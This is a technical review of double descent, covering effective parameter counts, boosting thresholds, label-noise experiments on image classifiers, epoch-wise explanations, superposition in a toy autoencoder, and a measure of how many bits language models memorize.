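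### What the new axis changes

Changing the axis doesn't change any model's test loss. A regression with 100 examples and 100 features is just as bad as before, but it now counts as extremely complex rather than moderately complex.

The result is also partly circular. When the weights don't depend on the labels, label noise with variance s² gives a prediction a variance of s² times the sum of the squared weights, as Curth and colleagues write. The effective number at test inputs is therefore the variance part of the test loss, multiplied by n/s². The peak in regression consists mostly of variance, so a plot of test loss against this number would almost certainly put the peak at the far right. The number also doesn't determine the loss. Two models in the table have an effective number of 100, but the larger has an excess risk of 4.33 and the smaller 5.44, because the larger model misses less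 of the signal.

The measure still provides information that the number of parameters doesn't. It could help in choosing between models that all fit their training data perfectly, because computing it requires new inputs but not their labels. Curth and colleagues tried this on boosted models with different tree sizes and learning rates. Models with a lower effective number of parameters tended to have a lower test loss, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

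The distinction between training and test inputs also helps explain why statisticians took so long to notice the second descent. Much of the classical theory concerns how well a model predicts new labels at its training inputs. At those inputs, every model that fits the training data perfectly repeats the training labels, whatever its size. All such models therefore have the same expected error, so a second descent is impossible under this measure.

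Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, object that the counts of Luan and Curth suit only linear smoothers and include only variance. Their alternative applies to any prediction method. They take the gap between a model's test and training losses, and work out how many features an ordinary least-squares regression would need for the same gap. In their example with 100 training examples and up to 300 features, the model with the lowest test loss lies past the threshold but has fairly low complexity on this scale. One version of the measure includes bias as well as variance. However, the calculation starts from an estimate of the test loss, so it can't independently explain why that loss is high or low. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) also uses this gap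 as a measure that could extend to neural networks, and notes that it depends on the signal in the data as well as on the model.

### A peak in boosting from a single setting

The most direct reply is an experiment on boosting. Boosting software usually limits the thresholds at which a tree may split a feature, mainly to save computing time. In *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, Kanoh (2026) varied only the number of thresholds and kept the depth and number of trees fixed. Test error rose to a peak and then fell again in three widely used boosting programs.

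Kanoh can also predict roughly where the peak lies. A tree of depth two can combine thresholds on two different features, so he counts one constant, one term per threshold and one per pair of thresholds on different features. This total is an upper limit on how many independent patterns the trees can express. He trained on 1,000 examples from his main dataset, which has eight features describing housing in California. The count reaches 1,000 at 47 thresholds, or about six per feature, and the error peaked near there. Deeper trees allow more combinations, and their peak came at fewer thresholds. Larger training sets moved the peak to more thresholds, and wrong labels made it higher.

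The rise and the later fall appeared on average in all 18 datasets of a benchmark. Both were large under one program's default settings, with a median rise of 0.40 standard deviations of the target and a median fall of 0.46. But Kanoh trained for up to a million rounds, and there was no pronounced peak early in training, much as in regression with early stopping.

Belkin and colleagues' original boosting curve depended on a switch between settings, but boosting can produce double descent without one. In contrast, a random forest's test error fell steadily when Kanoh gave it more thresholds, which agrees with the results of Curth and colleagues and of Buschjäger and Morik.

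Kanoh's explanation for the boosting peak closely resembles the one for regression. He studied a simplified version of boosting that ignores the remaining errors when choosing splits. Near the peak, the number of directions that the trees can distinguish approaches the number of examples, and the weakest directions become extremely weak. With more thresholds, the number of directions levels off and the weakest ones strengthen again. Curth and colleagues could fairly describe this as a fixed number of directions in an improving basis. A single setting can therefore act through two mechanisms, and finding them doesn't make the peak an artefact of plotting.

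### Extending the count to neural networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. A trained network has no obvious list of weights on its training labels, but Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, reconstructed one by treating each small training step as a linear change in the network's output. With squared loss, that change is a weighted sum of the differences between the training labels and the network's current predictions. Those predictions are built from earlier steps, so adding up all the steps gives the final output as a weighted sum of labels plus a term from the network's random initialization.

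In a test on a three-layer network that told handwritten 3s from 5s, the approximation had negligible error with small learning rates, and it was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single linear approximation around the starting weights, as in lazy training. Jeffares and colleagues then trained networks of increasing width to distinguish photos of cats and dogs. They again found double descent. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters at test inputs fell and diverged from the number at training inputs.

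This is good evidence that the measure is informative about networks that learn their features, though the experiments so far are small. The method needs the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues say probably takes too much computation for extremely large networks. The simple link with variance also weakens. In a tree, the labels help decide where the splits go, so changing a label also changes the weights applied to the labels. Curth and colleagues acknowledge this for trees, and it must hold for networks too, since the labels shape the features at every training step. Barak and his co-authors avoid the problem in their work on image classifiers by measuring complexity as the number of examples that a whole training procedure can fit.

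## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran, Boaz Barak and their co-authors introduced a measure of how many examples a training procedure can fit. It puts model size, training time and dataset size on a single scale, and they used it to explain many experiments on modern networks. In the best known of these experiments, they deliberately gave some of the training photos wrong labels.

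The experiment used CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photos each show one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a deer. The networks were versions of ResNet-18 with different widths. Each layer applies a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. A network of width k has k filters in its first group of layers, then 2k, 4k and 8k in the later groups. The standard ResNet-18 has k = 64 and was the largest tested. Doubling k roughly quadruples the number of weights.

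The team trained each network for 4,000 epochs with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% label noise. They drew the wrong labels once, before training, so each mislabeled photo kept the same wrong label in every epoch and the network could memorize it.

With label noise, test error fell as the networks got wider, rose to a peak at about the width where training error first came close to zero, and then fell again as the networks approached the standard width. More wrong labels made the peak higher and moved it to wider networks, since a network needs more parameters to fit more exceptions.

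The paper's opening plot, for 15% label noise, measures test error against labels that contain the same noise. Even a perfect classifier would have 15% error on that plot, and one that misclassifies a tenth of the photos would have about 23%. The later plots use the correct labels.

### Effective model complexity

Barak and his co-authors define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as

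EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε,

where ε is a small number. The procedure includes the network, the method for updating its weights, the number of epochs and any regularization. The n examples come from the same source as the real training data, with the same share of wrong labels.

"Deep Double Descent" hypothesizes that raising the effective model complexity (EMC) lowers the test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two are about equal, raising the EMC may lower or raise the test error.

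Suppose a network trained for 1,000 epochs can fit at most 20,000 noisy photos, so its EMC is 20,000, and the dataset has 50,000 photos. Widening the network raises its EMC past 50,000, and test error can peak on the way, which is model-wise double descent. Training the same network for longer also raises its EMC, which gives the epoch-wise form. In the sample-wise form, the EMC stays at 20,000 while the dataset grows from, say, 5,000 photos to 50,000. In networks that train only their last layer, the EMC is the number of features, so test error peaks at the same point as in linear regression.

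Older complexity measures from learning theory, such as the VC dimension, don't depend on the labels or the length of training, so they can't explain why the peak in test error moves when labels are wrong, or why one network can have a peak partway through training.

The definition is loose. The team set ε, the training error it allows, to 0.1 and acknowledges having no principled way to choose it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a network that has learned all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones has a training error of 5% and already counts as fitting the data. The team also can't predict the width of the critical region around the threshold. The hypothesis allows either outcome inside that region, so it predicts where a peak can occur, but not whether one will occur or how high it will be.

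### When more data makes translation worse

The sample-wise effect appeared most clearly in translation. The team trained transformers of different sizes to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 examples, with 80,000 updates each and no added label noise. The larger training set lowered test loss for most model sizes but raised it for some intermediate ones.

More data generally lowers test loss, but it also moves the peak in the curve of test loss against model size towards larger models. At those intermediate sizes, the shift outweighed this improvement. In the image experiments, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and four times as many photos brought no improvement across a range of model sizes.

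Both results come from training to completion. When the team instead stopped each translation model at its best point, more data always helped.

### Why wrong labels raise the peak

Suppose the training data labels one photo of a frog as a deer. A network with no capacity to spare can fit this label only by changing weights it also uses for other photos, so it may start to classify new photos of frogs as deer. Barak and his co-authors suggest that at the threshold the network can express effectively only one function that fits all the training data, and that forcing that function to fit wrong labels ruins its overall structure.

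A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways. Some of these fit the mislabelled photo while barely changing the function elsewhere, and training tends to find one of them. In linear regression, this happens because gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights. Barak and his co-authors wrote that they did not yet understand why it happens in deep networks.

They tested part of this explanation by training five networks, each with a different random draw of wrong labels, and taking their most common answer. This reduced error most near the peak. Errors shared by all five networks would remain after the vote, so much of the error near the peak must depend on which photos had wrong labels.

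The team doesn't think randomness is essential, though. If a fixed but very complicated rule decided which labels were wrong, a perfect classifier could learn the rule and make no errors, but the labels would be effectively random for a real network, and the test error would have the same peak. On this view, adding label noise is a convenient way to make the data harder for the network to express. This agrees with linear regression, where regular patterns that the model can't express have the same effect as noise.

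### What happens without label noise

If the peak depends on difficulty, a hard enough task should produce one even with correct labels. The results below partly confirm this. They come from Barak and his co-authors' summary of their experiments. CIFAR-100 is a collection of photos similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes instead of ten.

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
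|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, ResNet-18's test error levelled off near the interpolation threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as label noise increased. On CIFAR-100 and translation tasks, error peaked as model size increased, even without added noise. However, no setting without added noise produced a peak over training time, an early hint that epoch-wise double descent may have a different cause.

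Data augmentation, which shows the network randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each photo, moved the peak in test error to larger models. The network has to fit many versions of every photo, which lowers its effective model complexity (EMC). When the team varied weight decay in a ResNet-18 with 20% label noise, test error also rose and fell much as it does with model size.

Stopping each network's training at its lowest test error usually removed the model-wise peak. Barak and his co-authors consider this consistent with their hypothesis, because a network whose training stops early never reaches the threshold. The one exception they found was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where the peak remained even with the best stopping time.

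### Why error can peak during training

In the epoch-wise experiments, how test error changed during training depended on the size of the network. In small networks, it kept falling throughout. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, it followed the classical U-shaped curve. In large networks, it fell, rose and fell again. The large ResNet-18, trained with 20% label noise, showed this last pattern under three optimizers and three learning-rate schedules. In some cases, the final error was below the first minimum, so stopping as soon as the error began to rise would have produced a worse model.

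Barak and his co-authors attribute this to the EMC rising during training. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute it instead to parts of a model learning at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve. Two such curves can add up to double descent when their lowest points come at different times.

They derived this for linear regression with many more examples than features. After t steps of gradient descent, the excess risk is close to a sum with one term for each feature:

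U(t) = v · b² · (1 − ηv)^(2t) + (s²/n) · (1 − (1 − ηv)^t)².

Here v is the variance of the feature, b is its true weight, η is the step size, s² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. The first part is error from signal the model hasn't learned yet, which shrinks with time. The second part is error from fitting noise, which grows. A feature with a larger variance goes through its U-shaped error curve sooner.

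In one example, two features contribute equally to the target, with v · b² = 1 for both, s²/n = 1 and η = 0.1. The first feature has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01. The excess risk starts at 2 and falls to 1.49 after 7 steps, when the model has learned much of the first feature. It climbs to 1.90 by step 45 as the model fits noise along that feature, falls to 1.50 around step 700 as the model learns the second feature, and then rises back towards 2.

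Multiplying the second feature's step size by 100 makes the two curves coincide. The peak disappears, and the lowest excess risk drops from 1.49 to 1.00. With a single step size, no stopping time was good for both features.

This model has far fewer features than examples and never comes close to fitting its noisy training data, so its peak is unrelated to the interpolation threshold. It shows that a peak over training time can arise without any change from too little capacity to enough. This isn't strictly a counterexample to the hypothesis of Barak and his co-authors, which covers only neural networks trained on natural data.

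Heckel and Yilmaz then looked for the same cause in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They calculated that the last layer of a five-layer network would learn much faster than the earlier layers. Giving the last layer a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. In ResNet-18, slowing down the later half of the layers also removed the double descent.

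These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. On their own, they don't rule out the explanation based on the EMC, because smaller steps also change how quickly the network fits the wrong labels. Heckel and Yilmaz's second piece of evidence concerns variance. The model-wise peak occurs because variance rises and then falls as networks grow. In their five-layer network, variance kept rising throughout training, so a fall in variance can't explain the second descent over time.

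Heckel and Yilmaz's theory for neural networks is less secure than these experiments. It gives only an upper limit on the error of a two-layer network, and the network's width must grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of examples. For 50,000 photos, that is a width of about 10^47, though they say the requirement could be relaxed.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They studied a linear model that learns from the output of another linear model, the teacher. Some of its input features are strong and others weak, and it learns the strong ones faster. In the simplest case its test error is

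½ · (1 + Q − 2R),

where R measures how well the model's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures how large they are. At first R grows and the error falls. After the model has learned what it can from the strong features, Q keeps growing while R barely changes, so the error rises. Later the model learns the weak features, R grows again and the error falls a second time. If the strong features are 100,000 times stronger than the weak ones, the second descent practically never comes.

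This calculation also explains how weight decay can remove the peak. Stopping after t steps of size η has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(ηt) to the weight-decay penalty λ, which makes the total penalty

λ + 1/(ηt).

As training continues, the second term disappears but λ remains. The model needs large weights to use weak features, so if λ is large enough, it never learns them. Pezeshki and colleagues compared this prediction with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. In both the model and the ResNet, strong weight decay prevented overfitting, intermediate weight decay gave a single U-shaped error curve, and weak weight decay gave double descent.

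Only the shapes of the curves match. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strong and weak features in their linear model by hand, and the comparison doesn't show which photo features ResNet-18 learns late.

### Separating correct and wrong labels inside the network

Learning at different speeds may explain why the error falls again, but not how a network can memorize thousands of wrong labels and still classify new photos well. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) examined the internals of networks that do both. They trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, for between 100,000 and a million epochs, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled examples separately.

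The seven-layer network was the only one with double descent. For the first 100 epochs, it learned only the correct labels. It then began to fit the wrong ones as well, and its test loss rose. At about epoch 7,000, when it fitted the wrong labels well, its test loss started to fall.

Kubo and colleagues averaged each layer's activations (the outputs of its neurons) over training photos of frogs labelled "frog" and over those labelled as something else, then measured how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction. At first the directions were nearly the same. From around epoch 1,000 they moved apart, most of all in the layers near the output. The network processed new photos that it classified correctly much like the correctly labelled training photos, and new photos that it misclassified much like the wrongly labelled ones.

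Some separation is unavoidable. The network has to give different answers for two similar frogs, so its internal responses must differ somewhere before the output. But separation doesn't guarantee double descent. The five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one, yet its test loss never rose. The three-layer network separated the groups less, and its test loss rose and did not recover, even though it eventually fitted all the labels about as well as the others.

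Kubo and colleagues also noticed that one neuron in the second hidden layer of the seven-layer network became far more active than the rest around the time the test loss began to fall. Its activity depended on what a photo showed and hardly at all on the assigned label. They suggest that this neuron helps compress the general pattern into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorize the wrong labels.

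If this explanation is right, memorized examples and general features would stop competing once the network had enough capacity to represent them separately. However, the evidence is mostly about timing, and similar neurons also appeared late in training in the two smaller networks, which had no double descent. A direct test would be to suppress the neuron during training and see whether the test loss still falls.

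### The last layer and the features it reads

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input into a list of features called its representation. The readout is the last layer, and it turns these features into a score for each class. A network can make mistakes because its features are poor or because its readout uses good features badly.

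To distinguish these cases, they froze the encoder at intervals during training and fitted a new readout, called a linear probe, with strong weight decay. If the probe does better than the network's own readout, the features contain useful information that the network isn't using. They also measured how tangled the classes were by finding how many random combinations of the features were needed for a flat boundary to separate one class from another. A third measure, alignment, estimates how strongly the current features would push a readout towards a given set of labels.

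In a network with label noise and epoch-wise double descent, the probe predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network itself did, for both training and test examples. While test accuracy was falling, the probe's accuracy stopped improving, the classes became more tangled and alignment decreased. As test accuracy recovered, alignment with the noisy training labels overtook alignment with the correct ones. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the double descent and these warning signs disappeared.

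They conclude that the double descent came from an unusual way of training, in which the features deteriorate and the wrong labels then dominate the updates to the readout. The control experiment shows that both the peak and the warning signs depended on the wrong labels. It doesn't show that the warning signs caused the peak, since label noise could have produced each separately. Barak and his co-authors had also found no epoch-wise peak without added noise.

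The recovery is harder to explain on this account, because it isn't obvious why accuracy on new photos should improve if the wrong labels increasingly drive the readout. The separation that Kubo and colleagues observed is one possible explanation, since a readout could then fit the wrong labels using activations that most new photos don't produce. Neither experiment tested this directly.

Chou and colleagues' doubts about artificial setups apply less to model-wise double descent, which appeared on CIFAR-100 and in machine translation without added label noise. Barak and his co-authors also point out that real datasets often contain wrong labels. But a dataset with wrong labels always contains a general pattern too, so it's hard to tell how much of a network's capacity goes into storing individual examples.

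## A small autoencoder that stores examples before features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough that everything it stores can be plotted in two dimensions. As the number of training examples increases, the plot changes from showing individual examples to showing features that also apply to new data, and test loss peaks in between.

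The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, and the middle layer has only two dimensions. To store more than two features or examples there, the network has to give them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

### How superposition works

A feature in this sense is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other. If the network adds a third feature to the plane, reading out one feature also picks up part of another, which researchers call interference.

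Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one input. Suppose a single number h has to hold two nonnegative features, a and b. The network can store h = a − b and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If a = 0.7 and b = 0, the network recovers both correctly. The result is wrong only when both are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the two features get sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while a purely linear one always misses at least half.

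*Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, found that small networks learn such arrangements when their input features are sparse. Those networks had unlimited data, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorize. Henighan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, limited the data because they suspected that memorized examples suit superposition especially well. A language model that gave each memorized passage its own neuron would use its neurons very inefficiently. But two passages never occur at the same point in a text, so they could share neurons without interfering.

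### The model and its training

Each of the 10,000 features is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an average input has ten active features. Henighan and colleagues then rescaled every input to length 1. The network computes

h = Wx,

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights with m = 2 rows and 10,000 columns. Each feature has a column of two numbers, which is a point in the plane, and each input x is compressed to a point h in the same plane. The same weights compress the input and rebuild it. The list b contains one adjustable number, called a bias, for each feature. A negative bias suppresses small outputs.

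The loss is the squared error summed over features and averaged over examples. A network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1, because every input has length 1. Henighan and colleagues trained the network on T examples for 50,000 updates, using the whole training set for each update and a weight decay of 0.01. They repeated this with four random datasets for each T and averaged the test losses.

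### Polygons of examples and polygons of features

With few training examples, the columns of W are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors h of the training examples form a regular polygon, with one example at each corner.

A short calculation shows how such a polygon can store the examples. Two random inputs share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so suppose that no two training examples do. Place them evenly on a circle of radius r. When one of them is the input, the output before the biases is a blend of all the stored examples, in which the right one has weight r² and its neighbors on the circle have weight r² · cos(360°/T). The biases can subtract just enough to cancel the neighbors, and the ReLU removes everything further away. What remains is the right example multiplied by r² · (1 − cos(360°/T)), so the copy is perfect when

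r² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)).

The circle's radius is about 1.2 for 5 examples and 22.5 for 100. As the corners crowd together, the circle must grow to keep them distinguishable. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, this network could memorize any number of examples that share no features. In their trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest around T = 30.

With many training examples, the columns of W have the regular arrangement instead. The columns for five features form a pentagon, and the network barely represents the other 9,995 features. Most training examples contain at most one of these five, so their hidden vectors trace out a pentagon too.

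The polygon of examples can have many more corners than the polygon of features because an example is the same every time it appears, so training can set r and the biases to rebuild it exactly. A feature's value varies from input to input. A bias that cancels interference from a neighbor also subtracts a fixed amount from the feature itself, and no fixed amount is right for every value. Four features avoid this problem if their directions are at right angles or opposite, since directions at right angles don't interfere and the ReLU removes the negative interference between opposite ones. In a pentagon, neighboring directions overlap slightly, with a cosine of 0.31, but the benefit of a fifth feature seems to outweigh the errors.

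Five is not a strict limit, though. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analyzed a version with six features, only one of which is active in each input. In that version, a hexagon has a loss of about 0.048 and a pentagon has a loss of 0.069. But the hexagon is more complex by their measure, and their theory predicts that a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution when data is scarce.

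### How much room each example gets

To follow the change from examples to features, Henighan and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a training example as

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of hᵢ, and the sum runs over all training examples j, including i itself. If no other example overlaps with example i, the result is 1, which means that it has a whole dimension to itself.

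In a regular polygon with T corners, the numerator is r² and each term in the sum is r² times the squared cosine of an angle. The squared cosines of evenly spaced angles average one half, so the sum is r² · T/2 and

Dᵢ = 2/T = m/T.

Ten examples therefore get a fifth of a dimension each, and together they use both dimensions. The same formula works for features, with the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors. Five features arranged in a perfect pentagon would each get 0.4 of a dimension. The measured values were noticeably lower, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the combined effect of small overlaps with thousands of other features.

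For small T, the examples' dimensionality followed m/T, and the features had almost no dimensionality. For large T, five features had high dimensionality, and everything else had low dimensionality. For intermediate T, both examples and features had low dimensionality, and the average test loss rose to a clear peak, showing sample-wise double descent.

### Why there is a peak without label noise

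The autoencoder's target is its own input, so there are no wrong labels. Henighan and colleagues argue that the compression acts as noise instead. Two numbers can't represent 10,000 independent features, so some error is unavoidable. In linear regression, patterns that the model can't express also act as noise.

The geometry also suggests how test loss can rise above 1. When the network has stored only a few examples, a new input usually shares no features with any of them, so the output is zero. When it has stored hundreds, a new input shares features with several, so its hidden vector is a mixture of their positions. The output can then contain parts of stored examples that have nothing to do with the input, which gives a higher loss than outputting zeros.

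Other autoencoders do seem to need noise. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) found double and even triple descent in nonlinear autoencoders when much of the training data was very noisy. The peak was absent when at most 20% of their artificial training samples were noisy. The contrast with the toy model probably reflects a difference in the data. Rahimi and colleagues generated their artificial data from a smaller set of hidden factors, and they say that networks near the threshold learn this structure if there is little noise to memorize. The toy model's 10,000 features are independent, so they have no such structure to learn. Rahimi and colleagues also proved that linear autoencoders have no double descent, but the proof assumes enough examples to span every input dimension, which excludes the small datasets where the toy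 model memorizes.

The peak in the two-dimensional network is small, with test loss reaching only about 1.01 according to a comparison by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work. The second descent is shallow too. Five features make up about 0.05% of an average input, so learning them perfectly lowers the loss by only about 0.0005. The toy model is therefore better evidence of what a network stores than of how much the general features help.

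The effect also occurs with more than two hidden dimensions. When Henighan and colleagues varied both m and T, they found regions where more data increased test loss and regions where a larger network did. With m = 4, where training was more reliable, less weight decay and longer training both raised the bump in test loss, and a weight decay of 1 removed it. Regularization has a similar effect in linear regression and image classifiers.

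### Replications and the point where features appear

Jermyn found the same three regimes, but with different boundaries. In his networks, the middle regime began at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and general features appeared at 20,000, compared with 5,000. His test losses in the middle regime reached 5,000, so those networks produced outputs far larger than their inputs. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause of these differences, though the latter suspect a difference in training settings. A natural explanation for his lower boundary is that in a set of 100 examples, an average example shares a feature with about one other, so the assumption behind the polygon starts to fail.

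Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and made each one ten times as likely to be active. He again found double descent and similar hidden structures. Double descent also appeared with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers. In a later post, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, he reports that the peak in the smaller version came at one tenth of the original dataset size.

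Jermyn then tested two explanations for where general features appear. One was that weight decay keeps the weights too small to store any more examples. If so, stronger weight decay should make the features appear at smaller T, but it didn't move the transition. The other was that a network can't separate features until it has seen each of them several times, in different combinations. The transition should then depend on the expected number of appearances,

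T · (1 − S),

where S is the probability that a feature is zero. This prediction held. Across a wide range of S, the features appeared once each had occurred roughly ten times. With S = 0.999, that happens at about T = 10,000, between the boundaries in the original experiment and Jermyn's replication. Hobbhahn's earlier peak fits as well, since his features were ten times as frequent. The pattern was less tidy in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn doubted that it was the whole story.

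### The disordered middle

Henighan and colleagues could not explain what their networks were doing between the two regimes. Jermyn, Chris Olah and Henighan offered an answer in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a set of informal research notes. They trained with various learning rates and found that the disorder came partly from training getting stuck on poor solutions, a particular risk with so few hidden dimensions. The best solutions they found in this range still memorized. As the dataset grew beyond about 1,000 examples, too many examples shared features for the networks to store each one exactly, and the networks gradually began to store clusters of similar examples instead.

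Memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. At that point, the best solution switched abruptly to the general features.

By then, each feature has appeared about 500 times. Ten appearances seem to be enough for training to find the features, but the features don't become the best way to fit the training data until much later. With between about 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the original networks learned general features even though a memorizing solution would have had a lower training loss. Better training might therefore have made them generalize worse. These findings are about training loss, so they don't show where the test loss of well-trained networks would peak, or how high.

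*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar intermediate stage in models that generate new samples. As the training set grows, memorization declines and general patterns take over. A third group of outputs, called spurious patterns, becomes common near this transition and then rare again. Models with fewer parameters make the transition with less data.

### One repeated example in place of a feature

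All the training examples so far were different. Jermyn also trained a two-dimensional network on a set of 30,000 examples that included five copies of one example. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth feature it would have learned without the repeats.

When several examples were repeated, each replaced one feature. When more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features. But when an example appeared only two or three times, the results looked the same as with no repetition.

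Jermyn explained the threshold by comparing how much each option reduces the training loss. In a dataset of T examples, a feature is active about T · (1 − S) times, and learning it perfectly improves the output each time. An example has about N · (1 − S) active features, where N is the total number of features. If the example appears R times, storing it improves R · N · (1 − S) feature values. Storing the example is therefore the better option when

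R > T/N.

In his experiment, T/N is 3. Each feature is active about 30 times in the training data, while the five copies together contain about 50 active feature values. With three copies, the two options would be roughly equal.

This estimate ignores constant factors, so Jermyn tested it by varying the number of repeats and the dataset size. For larger values of T/N, networks began to store the example at about R = 0.4 · T/N, which supports the proportional relationship. For small values, they needed more than T/N repeats. The data was noisy, and near the threshold some networks stored the example for a while and then lost it during training.

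A related network can also combine stored examples with general structure. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an autoencoder that removes noise from its input. They assumed that the training data falls into well-separated clusters, some of which consist of copies of a single example. They proved that the loss then has a local minimum in which each copied example takes up one hidden unit and the remaining units capture the main variation within the other clusters. Training also produced this mixture in their experiment.

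A unit that holds a copied example can't be used for general structure, so examples and features compete here as well. Losing one unit matters little in a wide network, but Jermyn's network had room for only five features, so a single example had a large effect. According to the July notes, the best solution at his dataset size without repeats would also be to memorize clusters, so better training might have left no general features to displace.

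### From the toy model to larger networks

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that large language models use superposition heavily and that their loss agrees with the predictions of a similar toy model. Stored passages and general features could therefore share directions in these models too. But sharing causes less interference when there are more dimensions. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, which is 1/2 in a plane and 1/4,000 in a layer with 4,000 dimensions. In such a layer, one stored passage would be more likely to interfere slightly with many features than to replace one completely. The damage could still add up if a model stored many passages, which is why experiments on repeated text in language models are a more direct test.

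The toy model also has no counterpart to a two-layer circuit like the induction head, so it can show competition for capacity within one layer, but not whether memorization disrupts a computation that spans several layers.

Chris Olah made a first attempt to find memorized examples in a slightly more realistic network, a classifier of handwritten digits with 512 hidden units. He changed the dimensionality measure to use the single direction in which an example stands out most from the others. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to look odd. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized them, but he called the evidence far from conclusive.

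Hobbhahn reproduced the pattern but found that both it and the ranking of the images hardly changed between a network's random starting weights and the end of training. An untrained network can't have memorized anything, so a high score may mean only that an image is unusual.

Image generators provide better evidence. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, a memorized example strongly activates very few hidden units, while other inputs spread their activity over more of them. They measured this unevenness in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used text-to-image model. When they compared a memorized image with a non-memorized one, the memorized image had more uneven activity about 99% of the time. This suggests that memorized images have a distinctive internal form in a large model too, but it doesn't show that storing them displaced any general features.

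## How many bits a transformer can store per parameter

The two-dimensional autoencoder had room for about five features. A language model has room for far more. Knowing how much text it can store helps us judge whether that text crowds out anything else. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measure this capacity in bits by using a model to compress its own training data.

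### Memorization as compression

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. A method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file, in which a token with probability p takes up about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a token that the model is almost sure of takes nearly none. If a passage is easier to compress with the trained model than without it, the model must hold some information about the passage:

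stored bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it.

With ordinary text, this difference includes general knowledge, such as the arithmetic that lets a model predict the answer to a sum. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a reference model, which has learned general patterns from a much larger body of text, and count only what the trained model adds. For a passage x,

memorized bits = max(0, log₂(p_trained(x) / p_reference(x))).

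If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it.

A more common test is to give a model the opening of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. But a model can pass this test by predicting well, without having memorized the passage. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large sets of deduplicated web text, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

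### Filling a model with random tokens

To measure a model's capacity, the team needed data with no general patterns. They used sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Since no token helps predict another, any compression below 704 bits must come from memorization.

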